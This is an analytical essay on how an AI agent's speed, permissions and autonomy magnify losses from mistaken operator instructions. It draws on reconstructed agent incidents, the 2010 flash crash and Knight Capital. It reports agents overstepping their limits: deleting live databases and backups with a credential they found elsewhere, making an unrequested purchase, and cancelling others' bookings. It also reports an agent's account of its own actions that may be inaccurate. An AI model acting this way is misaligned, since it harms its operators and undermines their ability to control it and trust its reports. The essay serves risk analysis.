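# How speed, scope and autonomy change the damage done by a wrong instruction

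## What counts as a wrong instruction, and what makes an incident severe

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to use, such as a browser, a mail account or a command line, and acts on the results. People now give agents work that clerks and programmers used to do, and some of their instructions are wrong. The damage from a wrong instruction depends on how fast the agent works, how many systems it can reach, how often a person checks its work, and whether it detects the mistake and stops.

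Suppose that in November a mail-order shop delivered 400 parcels late. The manager tells an agent to write to the affected customers, apologise, and credit each account with £20, but attaches the wrong file, a list of all 40,000 customers. The shop is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that gives the agent its instructions. The agent's login opens only the mail system and the credit ledger, and those systems and their records are its scope. If the login allows one £20 credit per customer, the most money the shop can lose is £800,000. That upper limit is the exposure. If someone has to check the first fifty credits before the rest go out, the shop has a checkpoint, and the mistake probably ends there at a cost of £1,000. Without a checkpoint, the credits keep going out until a person notices, decides to halt the job and manages to halt it. The time from the first bad credit to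 the halt is the time to stop.

The agent in this story does exactly what the message says, which is faithful execution, so the fault lies in the order. A wrong instruction is an order, setting or statement from the operator that leads to a result the operator did not want when the agent carries it out or relies on it as given.

### Four ways for an instruction to be wrong

The shop's mistake was a wrong target. Typing £200 instead of £20 is the same kind of slip, but with a wrong value. In both cases, the instruction is clear and complete but contains a wrong detail.

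An instruction can be wrong because the operator left out a limit that seemed too obvious to mention, even if everything it does include is correct. If the manager had attached the correct list but forgotten to say "one credit per customer", someone with three late parcels might have received £60. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) gives larger, invented examples: an agent told to cut a company's costs might cancel an essential emergency service, and one told to clear a backlog of insurance claims might deny them all.

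An operator can also give the agent false information about its surroundings, such as saying that the live ledger is a test copy. False information may come from a source other than the order itself. Amazon traced one outage on its shopping site to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. An agent with access to the site's systems could have acted on the wiki directly, without an engineer in between.

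Finally, a harmless task can cause damage because of a hazard the operator forgot. The best-documented example comes from Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), who rebuilt reported agent incidents offline and ran current models through them in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. In one of those incidents, in July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit wiped a company's live database. In the rebuilt version, a user reports a broken search function in a demo application. An agent that repairs the function and then runs the project's own tests, as programmers normally do, wipes 1,206 live records, because the tests and the live site share one database. The models wiped the records in about half of the sessions. When the researchers pointed the tests at a temporary database and changed nothing else, all 15 sessions ended with the records intact.

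These mistakes leave evidence in different places, which affects how likely the agent is to catch them. A list of 40,000 late parcels may look odd beside a normal month's figures. An agent can detect a false claim about a test ledger by checking the ledger. In the Replit reconstruction, a project file included a statement that test and live data shared a database. A missing limit may leave no evidence until unwanted results start to accumulate.

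### Departures from a sound instruction

An agent can also do harm when the operator's instruction was sound. A workable test is whether the harm would still have happened if the agent had done the task in an ordinary way and done nothing more. If so, the instruction was wrong. Otherwise, the agent departed from a sound instruction.

Harm counts as damage from a wrong instruction only if it starts with the operator's own mistake. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of agent failures, includes a case that doesn't qualify. A user asked OpenAI's Operator, a browsing agent, to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen. The request didn't require a purchase, so the agent added that step itself. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) limits "unintended behavior" to cases like this, in which the instruction is fully benign and the harm comes from actions outside what the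 user would accept. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) separates operator-side failures, in which a well-meaning operator misspecifies, misconfigures or overscopes an agent, from the agent's own misreadings and from prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that redirects the agent.

The test does not settle every case. Raghavan and Schneier mention an agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Either the user forgot to set a limit or the agent overstepped. An ordinary attempt to book a full class ends on a waiting list, which suggests the agent overstepped, but the distinction will always be somewhat unclear when an order names a goal and leaves the means open.

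Press reports mix the two groups. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* blamed an agent for the loss of a finished season of a Swedish competition show. The broadcaster's investigation attributed the loss to "the human factor". Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed source they could open. They confirmed 168 as they stood and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name. Only two conflicted with their sources, including the Swedish case. Reports are therefore fairly reliable about what happened, but it is harder to establish who was at fault.

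According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Standard, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer system for 13 hours. Amazon said the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. The two accounts could both be true, because overly broad access would have allowed the agent to carry out the deletion it chose. Neither account includes what the engineers asked for, so outsiders can't tell whether the instruction was wrong.

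The same gap affects a case that most people treat as disobedience. In April 2026 an agent working for PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car-rental businesses, ran into a credential mismatch, found an access token stored elsewhere, and used it to delete the firm's live database and backups. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* quoted the founder as saying that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative". The agent's written account included "you never asked me to delete anything". Yet Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), which printed that account, also mentioned a command to "clean up unused resources" that the agent had misread. If there was such a command, a loosely worded order played some part. The agent's account cannot settle this, because agents often misreport what they did.

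Wang and colleagues' classification of 72 incidents with real-world harm doesn't show what share began with a wrong instruction. Of the 72, 62 involved no attacker. The most common causes were a wrong target (23) and unchecked authority (21), meaning a high-impact action for which a human process would have required a confirmation or a narrower scope. Agents that left their assigned scope account for 10, and agents that broke an explicit rule for 7. These labels don't reliably separate the operator's mistakes from the agent's, because where a report named several causes, the researchers picked the one closest to the agent's decision. The deletion of a wrong database therefore counts as "wrong target" even if the order was unclear. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends treating an incident as a chain of causes, which suits wrong instructions better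 than a single label does. The last link is the agent's own error, and earlier links include the task definition, the agent's tools and the information it had.

### Severity, expected loss and total loss

Severity is the size of the loss when an incident happens. Expected loss is the average loss per wrong instruction, including those that someone caught before they did any damage. Total loss is the sum of losses over all use, so it also grows with the number of wrong instructions people issue.

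Incident records are mostly evidence about severity. Ezell and colleagues adopt the definition of an AI incident from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It requires actual harm, and an event that could plausibly have led to harm is only a "hazard". A wrong customer list that the agent questioned and the manager replaced would not appear in any incident database, so nobody can work out an expected loss from such databases alone.

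A single change can push these quantities in opposite directions. Suppose the shop replaces its agent with one that is better at spotting odd lists and, trusting it, drops the check on the first fifty credits. Most wrong lists now cost nothing, but the few that the agent misses run to the end. The typical incident is therefore far more severe than before, even though expected loss may well have fallen. A daily cap on credits makes the worst incident smaller but doesn't make mistakes rarer.

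Total loss can rise even when each use becomes safer. Among the incidents that Wang and colleagues judged suitable for replication, those without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. In runs through 63 of the rebuilt incidents, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm 12% of the time, compared with 15% to 35% for five other models. These figures are only loosely comparable. The incident counts measure reports rather than money lost, and may partly reflect closer attention from journalists, while the harm rates come from reconstructions. Still, more incidents and fewer errors per attempt are consistent with use growing faster than reliability.

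### What the model can do and what the operator allows

In the example with the better agent, the model became more capable and the shop also removed a check. Only the first is a change in the model. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines capability as how well an agent performs on benchmarks, and autonomy as how far it acts without the user's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks autonomy by what is left for the user to do, so the same model could run at any level. A user acting as a "collaborator" can take over the work at any point. An "approver" hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs consent, and an "observer" has activity logs and an emergency off switch.

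Permissions are another separate choice. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the word "affordances" for the opportunities to act that an environment gives a system. A model that knows how to write a persuasive email cannot send one until somebody connects it to a mail server, and even then the operator can limit what the connection permits. Identical models can therefore carry different risks depending on whether they run in an isolated test environment or have working tools, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action and not on who approved it, so a manager's approval does not make a deletion reversible.

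Speed also depends mostly on the operator. Some models produce text faster than others, but the operator decides how many copies run at once and whether they pause.

In practice, people give more capable agents more autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* describes an earlier scheme, by Morris and colleagues, that fits this pattern, with higher autonomy arriving as capability grows. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes that an agent's capability should inform how much autonomy it may have, but not determine it. Where operators ignore that advice, a comparison between last year's agent and this year's mixes a change in the model with a change in how much autonomy people gave it.

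### Wiener's argument and the reply to it

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, set out the worry about fast machines and mistaken orders in *Science* in May 1960, before any of these systems existed. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from the observation that machines can outrun people without being cleverer, because over a limited range they are faster. People may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished. Because humans act slowly, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified", just as a driver who reacts too late hits the wall.

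Control works by feedback, so a machine's owner needs to know when its course is wrong as well as have the power to change it. Wiener compares this to locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles are sound but patients cannot stand because they get no signal of where their limbs are. Similarly, a machine with a working off switch can be out of control if its owner doesn't know that something is wrong.

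In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener remarks that if the boy had needed to search the library for the counter-spell, he might have drowned before finding it. In a second story, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsalable bottles "before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier". Both instructions are wrong because they lack a limit. The boy can see the water rising but has no means to stop it, while the owner could stop the factory at any time but does not know that he should. The factory is not especially fast, but the owner finds out about the problem six months too late. Wiener concludes that if a machine's action is too fast and irrevocable to interrupt, its users had better be sure that the purpose they put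 into it is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist, replied in the same journal that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage reproduced by Today in Science History, and its apparent intentions are those of the programmer. His argument rules out malice in the machine, but it doesn't solve the problem of the bottle factory, because a machine with no intentions of its own will still go on making bottles.

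A stronger reply is that an intelligent servant would ask before flooding the house. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker gives the example of an AI that is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and drowns a town to do it. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they assume that a machine could be brilliant enough to do enormous things yet fail to grasp what people meant, when reading a speaker's intentions in context is part of intelligence. He says they also assume people foolish enough to hand over control without testing. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, had made a similar case, proposing code that checks a plan with the programmers before acting on it. He quotes the objection of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that people can botch an instruction to "do what I mean" like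 any other, and that it might be easier for the machine to alter the programmers than to satisfy them. Loosemore finds this odd, because a system that has to ask before it acts would also have to ask before altering anybody.

That exchange was about imagined superintelligences. For an agent with a customer list, the evidence already rules out the extreme positions. Raghavan and Schneier hold that AI cannot yet grasp the unstated context of a request, but in the rebuilt incidents the five main models avoided the harm in at least two thirds of their runs, which is hard to reconcile with a flat denial. They also caused the harm in 18% to 33% of runs, so the intelligence of current models does not rule the scenario out. The PocketOS case counts against the assumption that nobody would hand over control carelessly, because the token carried no restriction on what it could do.

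Wiener anticipated part of the reply. People want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He meant this as a warning about domination, but it is partly good news for wrong instructions, because a servant that is not wholly subservient might refuse to keep fetching water. The shop's agent would have to notice that 40,000 late parcels is strange, treat that as a reason to stop, and get an answer before the money was gone. A more capable model is more likely to notice the problem, but the manager is also more likely to give it the whole ledger, with nobody checking the first fifty credits. Whether losses grow or shrink depends on which effect is larger.

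## Speed: how much damage is done before anyone can stop it

Military analysis has a more exact version of Wiener's worry about slow human reactions. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) defines a machine's "damage potential" as the damage it could do after it starts to go wrong and before its operator can correct it. For a weapon that picks its own targets, he says this depends on how dangerous the task is in its setting, how long a correction takes, how quickly the weapon can attack successive targets, how much ammunition it carries, and how far it can travel.

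Damage potential describes how severe a failure would be, and Scharre treats the probability of failure separately. The same software fault can do very different amounts of damage depending on the weapon's time, reach and ammunition. Scharre compares several anti-radar weapons that could all use the same sensor and targeting software, and supposes that the software mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the operator has chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. The Harpy circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours and has many more chances, but it destroys itself in the attack and can hit only one target. Scharre also includes a hypothetical drone with several missiles and no human supervision, which could keep firing until it ran out.

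### A formula for the loss

An office agent has equivalents of all five. The danger of the task and the speed of attack combine into a loss per minute. Distance becomes the number of systems the agent reaches. Ammunition becomes exposure, because an agent cannot spoil more records than it can open. If the damage builds up at a steady pace, then:

loss = the smaller of exposure and (loss per minute on one system × systems reached × minutes to stop)

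In symbols, this is L = min(E, r × n × T).

Suppose a firm uses the wrong list of customers when changing payment terms, and each wrongly changed record costs it $20. If a clerk changes 3 records a minute and a colleague stops the work after 40 minutes, the clerk has changed 120 records and the firm has lost $2,400. An agent that changes 600 records a minute would change 24,000 in the same time, and the firm would lose $480,000. If the agent's login gives it access to only 10,000 records, the loss stops at $200,000.

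The agent works 200 times as fast as the clerk, so to limit the harm to the same 120 records, the firm would have to stop it 200 times sooner, after 12 seconds. Having a colleague look in every half hour is a reasonable safeguard against a clerk's mistake, but it is almost useless against an agent working at this speed.

Exposure also affects how much a quicker response saves. The agent gets through all 10,000 records in 16 minutes and 40 seconds, so cutting the firm's time to stop it from 40 minutes to 20 saves nothing. Cutting it further, from 20 minutes to 10, saves $80,000. The clerk would need more than 55 hours of typing to spoil the same records, so stopping the clerk even a minute sooner reduces the loss.

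The example has one system, so n is 1. The loss per minute rises in proportion to the number of systems, and Scharre warns that identical copies of a weapon are likely to fail together.

People don't notice, decide and act faster when the machine they are watching speeds up. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, several automatic safety systems came on and the operators responded within 13 seconds of the first fault. But the operators took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a pressure valve had stuck open. During the Apollo 13 mission, the crew heard a bang and felt a jolt when an oxygen tank exploded, but they and ground control needed 17 minutes to find the source of the strange readings. These cases show that trained people who already know something is wrong can need far longer than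 12 seconds to find the cause. We can't use them to estimate how long an ordinary office would take, because Scharre chose them to show how hard diagnosis can be, and a reactor is much harder to understand than a customer ledger.

In dense traffic at motorway speed, a steering wheel is little help to an inattentive passenger in a self-driving car, who, like Wiener's driver, would react too late. Scharre calls it "merely the illusion of control". The same wheel is a real safeguard in a slow car with an attentive driver. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about software, and adds that oversight becomes harder still when several agents interact.

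### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that damage accumulates steadily, so it does not fit a single irreversible act. When the PocketOS agent deleted the firm's live database and backups, reportedly in nine seconds, the whole loss came with the deletion, and a response time of two minutes would have been no better than one of two hours. *Regulating AI Agents* doubts that emergency off switches and rollbacks, which restore an earlier state, will work against such actions. Useful safeguards for these actions have to operate beforehand, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for confirmation before high-impact actions, as well as ways to undo them where technically possible.

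The formula also fails when a mistake spreads and the rate of loss grows, because it understates both the loss and the benefit of a slightly faster response. Suppose the clerk's mistake starts at $60 a minute, but the rate doubles every five minutes because other departments copy the wrong terms into their own files. After 40 minutes the loss is $76,500 instead of $2,400. Stopping five minutes sooner would have prevented about half of that loss, compared with an eighth if the rate had stayed steady.

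Finally, harm may continue after the agent is halted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that once people have acted on harmful outputs, or the effects have spread into other systems, stopping the source can prevent further damage without undoing the earlier consequences. The time used in the formula is then too short. A firm that halts its agent after ten minutes may keep losing money for weeks because of invoices customers have already received.

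### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known case of a fast, faithfully executed order comes from the stock market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5% or 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) gives the explanation of staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The commissions expressed no view on the staff's conclusions.

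According to the edited summary of those findings in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), a mutual fund company decided at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it held. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program that sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The program finished in about 20 minutes. The company had earlier sold a similar quantity using both manual trading and programs that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

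If the staff are right, the order's flaw was a missing limit. Nobody told the program to sell the whole position in 20 minutes, but the company had tied its pace to trading volume, presumably so that it would sell quickly only when there were plenty of buyers. On most days that might have worked. On 6 May, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell very quickly. They bought the first contracts, then began selling them on, largely to each other. This raised volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few new long-term buyers had arrived.

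As a result, losses led to further losses. In one stretch of about 14 seconds, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell 1.7% in roughly the same 15 seconds. By then, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every E-mini transaction that day and on the three days before it, which help to explain why the speed of a sale matters. Short-term traders can hold contracts until a longer-term buyer turns up, but only so many. Over the four days, their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund was selling. When a sale that large is made in 20 minutes instead of five hours, short-term traders can reach their limit before enough other buyers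 arrive, and they will then take more only at a much lower price.

CME Group (2010), the exchange where the fund traded, disputed that the order was to blame. It replied the day after the report came out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the orders were being executed. The fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, and more than half of its selling took place while the market was rising. CME Group called the orders legitimate and consistent with market practice.

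Share of volume is a weak defence here, because so much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Net selling is a better measure of the pressure. By the staff's figures, longer-term sellers sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., while longer-term buyers took only about 50,000. The fund's program sold about 35,000 in those minutes, around two fifths of the longer-term selling and more than the gap between sellers and buyers.

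CME Group's point about timing is harder to answer. The program sold the other 40,000 or so contracts after 2:45, and prices still rose. Fast selling evidently pushed the market down only when buyers were scarce.

For the same reason, the comparison between 20 minutes and five hours is not controlled. The faster sale took place on a day of alarm about European government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the standing offers to buy E-minis had already fallen by 55% from their early-morning level. The faster sale also had no price limit, whereas the earlier one had taken account of price and involved people. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a different study with the same short title, note that nobody can replicate the circumstances or inspect the programs that were trading, and that several causes interacted.

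One of those possible causes was spoofing, the crime of placing orders with the intent to cancel them. In 2015 the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, of spoofing with large sell orders. It alleged that his program ran for more than two hours immediately before the crash and put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the E-mini price. Sarao later admitted contributing to an extreme order imbalance on several days, including 6 May, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

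Sarao's admission to an imbalance was not an admission that he caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues analysed the full list of buy and sell orders, millisecond by millisecond, and confirmed that the imbalance existed, but only at prices far from the current one. They found little or no relationship between imbalances that far away and later price movements. They judged it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and found the data consistent with the staff's explanation, a large sale executed disruptively in an already nervous market. The flash crash is decent evidence that an order without a price or time limit can do harm quickly under bad conditions, but it doesn't show how much smaller the harm would have been if the sale had been slower and nothing else had changed.

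### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million one morning in 2012. The main account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the regulator's case. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router filled each customer order by sending smaller orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. An old routine in the router, called Power Peg, used a counter to track when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

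In July 2012 Knight installed new code so its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. When the market opened on 1 August, a customer order with the setting switched on went to the new code on seven servers and to Power Peg on the eighth, which received no signal to stop.

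The eighth server was supposed to fill 212 customer orders. Over about 45 minutes, the router carried out more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares it had sold without owning. The eventual loss averaged a little over $10 million for each minute the router ran. This average is only a rough guide to what a few minutes cost, because the rate of bad orders changed during the morning and the loss depended on the prices at which Knight could get rid of the positions.

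Knight had chances to stop sooner. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring them, or a simple second check of the installation, could have prevented the whole event.

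When trading opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account it appeared in held positions from several sources. Their main monitoring tool relied on people to watch it, did not display the account's limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The flood of trades made the screens less accurate, so speed increased the time it took to stop the trading as well as the loss per minute. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. At that morning's average pace, the unwanted position would have passed $2 million in about a second.

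Knight's technology team then tried to find and fix the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. That left the old routine on those servers too, and more customer orders triggered it. In the formula, the attempted repair increased the number of systems reached, which raised the loss per minute.

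After the market opened, Knight's main failure was in responding to the problem rather than noticing it. Staff saw that something was badly wrong but kept trading while they looked for the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the usual sequence as detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, but adds that people can intervene before they have a full explanation. Knight could have stopped the losses from growing without knowing anything about Power Peg.

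The case also has limits as evidence about wrong instructions. Knight made a mistake in deploying its own software, which resembles a wrong setting more than a wrong order. The customers' orders were correct, and no manager told the router to buy billions of dollars of shares. The router also could not check what it was doing. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but nothing passed that information to the router. A modern agent with access to both systems might have noticed the contradiction. The case is still useful for showing how much money a firm can lose in 45 minutes when neither people nor software catch an error in time.

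### How speed can also shorten the time to stop

People often notice a problem after a certain number of bad results, which a faster agent produces sooner. The time to stop therefore often depends on the agent's speed, although the calculations so far have used a fixed number of minutes. Suppose the firm with the wrong customer list has a monitoring program that raises an alarm at the 60th suspicious change. The clerk reaches that change in 20 minutes and the agent in six seconds.

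If a manager then needs five minutes to decide and halt the work, the clerk makes 15 more changes and the total loss is $1,500. The agent makes 3,000 more and the loss is $61,200, nearly all of it from changes made during those five minutes. If the monitoring program can halt the agent within one second of the alarm, the agent makes only ten more changes and the loss is $1,400, slightly less than with the clerk. Most of the benefit therefore comes from letting the program halt the agent, because a fast alarm removes only a little of the difference if the work continues until a manager stops it.

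The flash crash of 6 May included a stop of this kind. When pending orders threatened to move the E-mini price by more than six index points, the exchange's computers suspended trading for five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that during such a pause traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through, and an auction then sets a new starting price. Prices steadied after the pause and soon began to rise. CME Group and the regulators' staff both credited the pause.

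They may be right, but the timing is not conclusive. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a closely related fund arrived later and later as the crash developed. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and the recovery followed immediately. Traders may have returned because they could see that the prices were out of date. The researchers called this idea preliminary and acknowledged that the pause may have been necessary for the correction.

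Automatic stops also did some harm that afternoon. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused when prices moved too far. Each pause made sense for the firm, because it gave people time to check whether the prices were real. But when many firms paused or withdrew together, some shares had almost no buyers left, and trades went through at a penny a share. An agent that stops halfway through a job can cause similar trouble for others who depend on its work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes holding back only the steps that depend directly on a disputed action and letting unrelated work continue. That would limit the disruption, provided the operator knows which steps depend on which.

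After the crash, regulators and exchanges introduced a five-minute halt for any covered share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. Scharre reports that by 2015 there were a handful of these halts on a normal day, but more than 1,000 on one day that August. Fast stops have to cause little enough disruption that people will tolerate unnecessary ones. Operators can instead slow the work itself. In 2022, Citigroup's algorithm sold slowly, which left time to cancel most of a mistaken order. But slowing the work gives up some of the speed that made automation attractive.

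Faster reversal also reduces the damage from each wrong action after it has happened. The clerk would need more than 130 hours to restore the 24,000 records that the agent could spoil in 40 minutes. An agent working at its usual pace could restore them in another 40 minutes, if the firm had kept the old values and nobody had yet relied on the new ones. After the market closed on the day of the flash crash, the exchanges and the brokers' own regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 p.m. levels. People who had made those trades got their positions back, but a trade made at a price 50% away stood. Many traders told the regulators' staff that the process was not transparent, and uncertainty about which trades would be cancelled made some firms less willing to keep trading.

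Operators also need to know what to reverse. Knight tried to fix its system by rolling back the update, which is often a sensible first step when a system breaks just after one, but the repair failed because the fault was in the older version.

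## Scope: how many systems one instruction reaches

When Knight's engineers tried to repair their router, they increased the number of servers running the faulty routine from one to eight. That number is n in the loss formula, which takes the smaller of exposure and r × n × T. In the example of the wrong customer list, n stayed at one. One instruction can reach many systems in three ways: the agent's login may give access to many of them, other systems may depend on the one the agent changes, or many copies of the agent may carry out the same instruction.

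Suppose the same firm keeps its customer records in five regional ledgers of 10,000 each. Its agent changes 600 records a minute, each wrong change costs $20, and staff need 40 minutes to stop the work. With a login for one ledger, the agent runs out of records before staff can stop it, and the firm loses $200,000, as before. With a login for all five, the firm could lose up to $1 million. The agent works no faster and still goes through one ledger at a time, but it changes 24,000 records before staff stop it, so the firm loses $480,000.

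Shared infrastructure makes the exposure hard to see. Suppose the agent can open only one ledger, but the invoicing, credit-control and sales systems all read from it, and each wrong record costs another $20 in each of those systems. Then n is 4 and the firm can lose $800,000. A manager who looked only at the agent's login would estimate $200,000.

Running more copies of an agent multiplies the loss per minute from a wrong instruction. Suppose the firm runs five copies and gives each a login for a single ledger. If all five receive the same wrong instruction, together they spoil 50,000 records in under 17 minutes, at a cost of $1 million. The narrow login limits what each copy can do, but the scope of the instruction is everything the copies can reach between them.

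### Why copies make the same mistake

Because identical weapons share their software flaws, Scharre recommends that armies add up the damage that all weapons of one type could do if they failed at the same time. He calls this total "aggregate damage potential". Soldiers in the same position may reach different conclusions, so thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. A fleet of autonomous weapons might therefore fail less often than soldiers and still be capable of a much worse disaster.

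Human staff who receive the same wrong instruction may all carry it out, as copies of an AI agent may, but somebody among the staff is more likely to object. Suppose a head office sends the wrong price list to 50 branches, and each branch clerk has a 10% chance of questioning it. If the clerks judge independently, the chance that nobody questions it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If 50 copies of an agent each had the same 10% chance but always judged alike, the chance that nobody questioned it would be 90%.

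This matters only if an objection in one branch protects the others. If each branch follows its own judgement, an average of 45 branches use the wrong list with either clerks or copies, though the number stays close to 45 with clerks and is either 50 or zero with copies. If one objection leads head office to withdraw the list, the clerks nearly always save most of the branches and the copies seldom do. A single agent's miss rate is the same in all these cases, so an operator can't use it to predict how a whole fleet will behave.

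Real copies are less uniform than this. Scharre was mainly concerned with software that follows fixed rules, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, and copies working in different places see different files. Most of the evidence on shared errors compares different models, and copies of one model presumably agree more often. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

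*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Human forecasters typically show correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide enough to support Scharre's contrast between people and machines. Neither study tested whether agents object to the same wrong orders.

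Better models seem to share more of their errors. On the smaller leaderboard, the regression by Kim and colleagues implies that two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agree on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for agreement due to accuracy alone, and harder questions explained little of the trend. Some of it could still come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two excellent models marked wrong for the same answer may both be right. If the trend is real, more capable models will miss fewer wrong instructions, but when one does miss an instruction, another company's model will be more likely to miss it too.

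### Tight coupling

How far a mistake spreads beyond the first system depends on how closely the others are tied to it. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, describes a system as tightly coupled when its processes cannot wait, its steps must come in a fixed order, only one method will work, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. In a tightly coupled system such as a dam, nobody can isolate a part that fails, and other parts then fail too. In a university, which is loosely coupled, someone can stand in for an absent teacher, students can take courses in a different order, and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision.

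In a tightly coupled system, n in the formula keeps rising while people are still working out what has happened. In a loosely coupled system, n may also rise, but slowly enough for someone to disconnect the first system from the rest. Nygard (2007) applied the idea of tight coupling to websites, where processes run very fast and engineers may have no way to separate one part from another.

Saved data delayed the spread of an outage in May 2026 at Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software, but did not stop it. Google Cloud suspended Railway's account, which immediately took down the control system that Railway ran on Google's computers. According to a summary of the incident report by Railway (2026), the company also had customers' programs on its own machines and on Amazon's. Those programs stayed reachable for a while because the computers that direct traffic had saved copies of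 their routes. The copies expired before Railway could restore the control system, and customers then lost these programs too, although the machines running them had not failed.

Perrow argues that some accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, where several small failures combine in a way that nobody foresaw. He considers accidents that begin with one simple failure far more common, and preventable. A wrong number in a command is closer to this second kind, so his theory helps explain why the mistake spreads but gives no reason to think it unavoidable.

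### A mistyped command at Amazon

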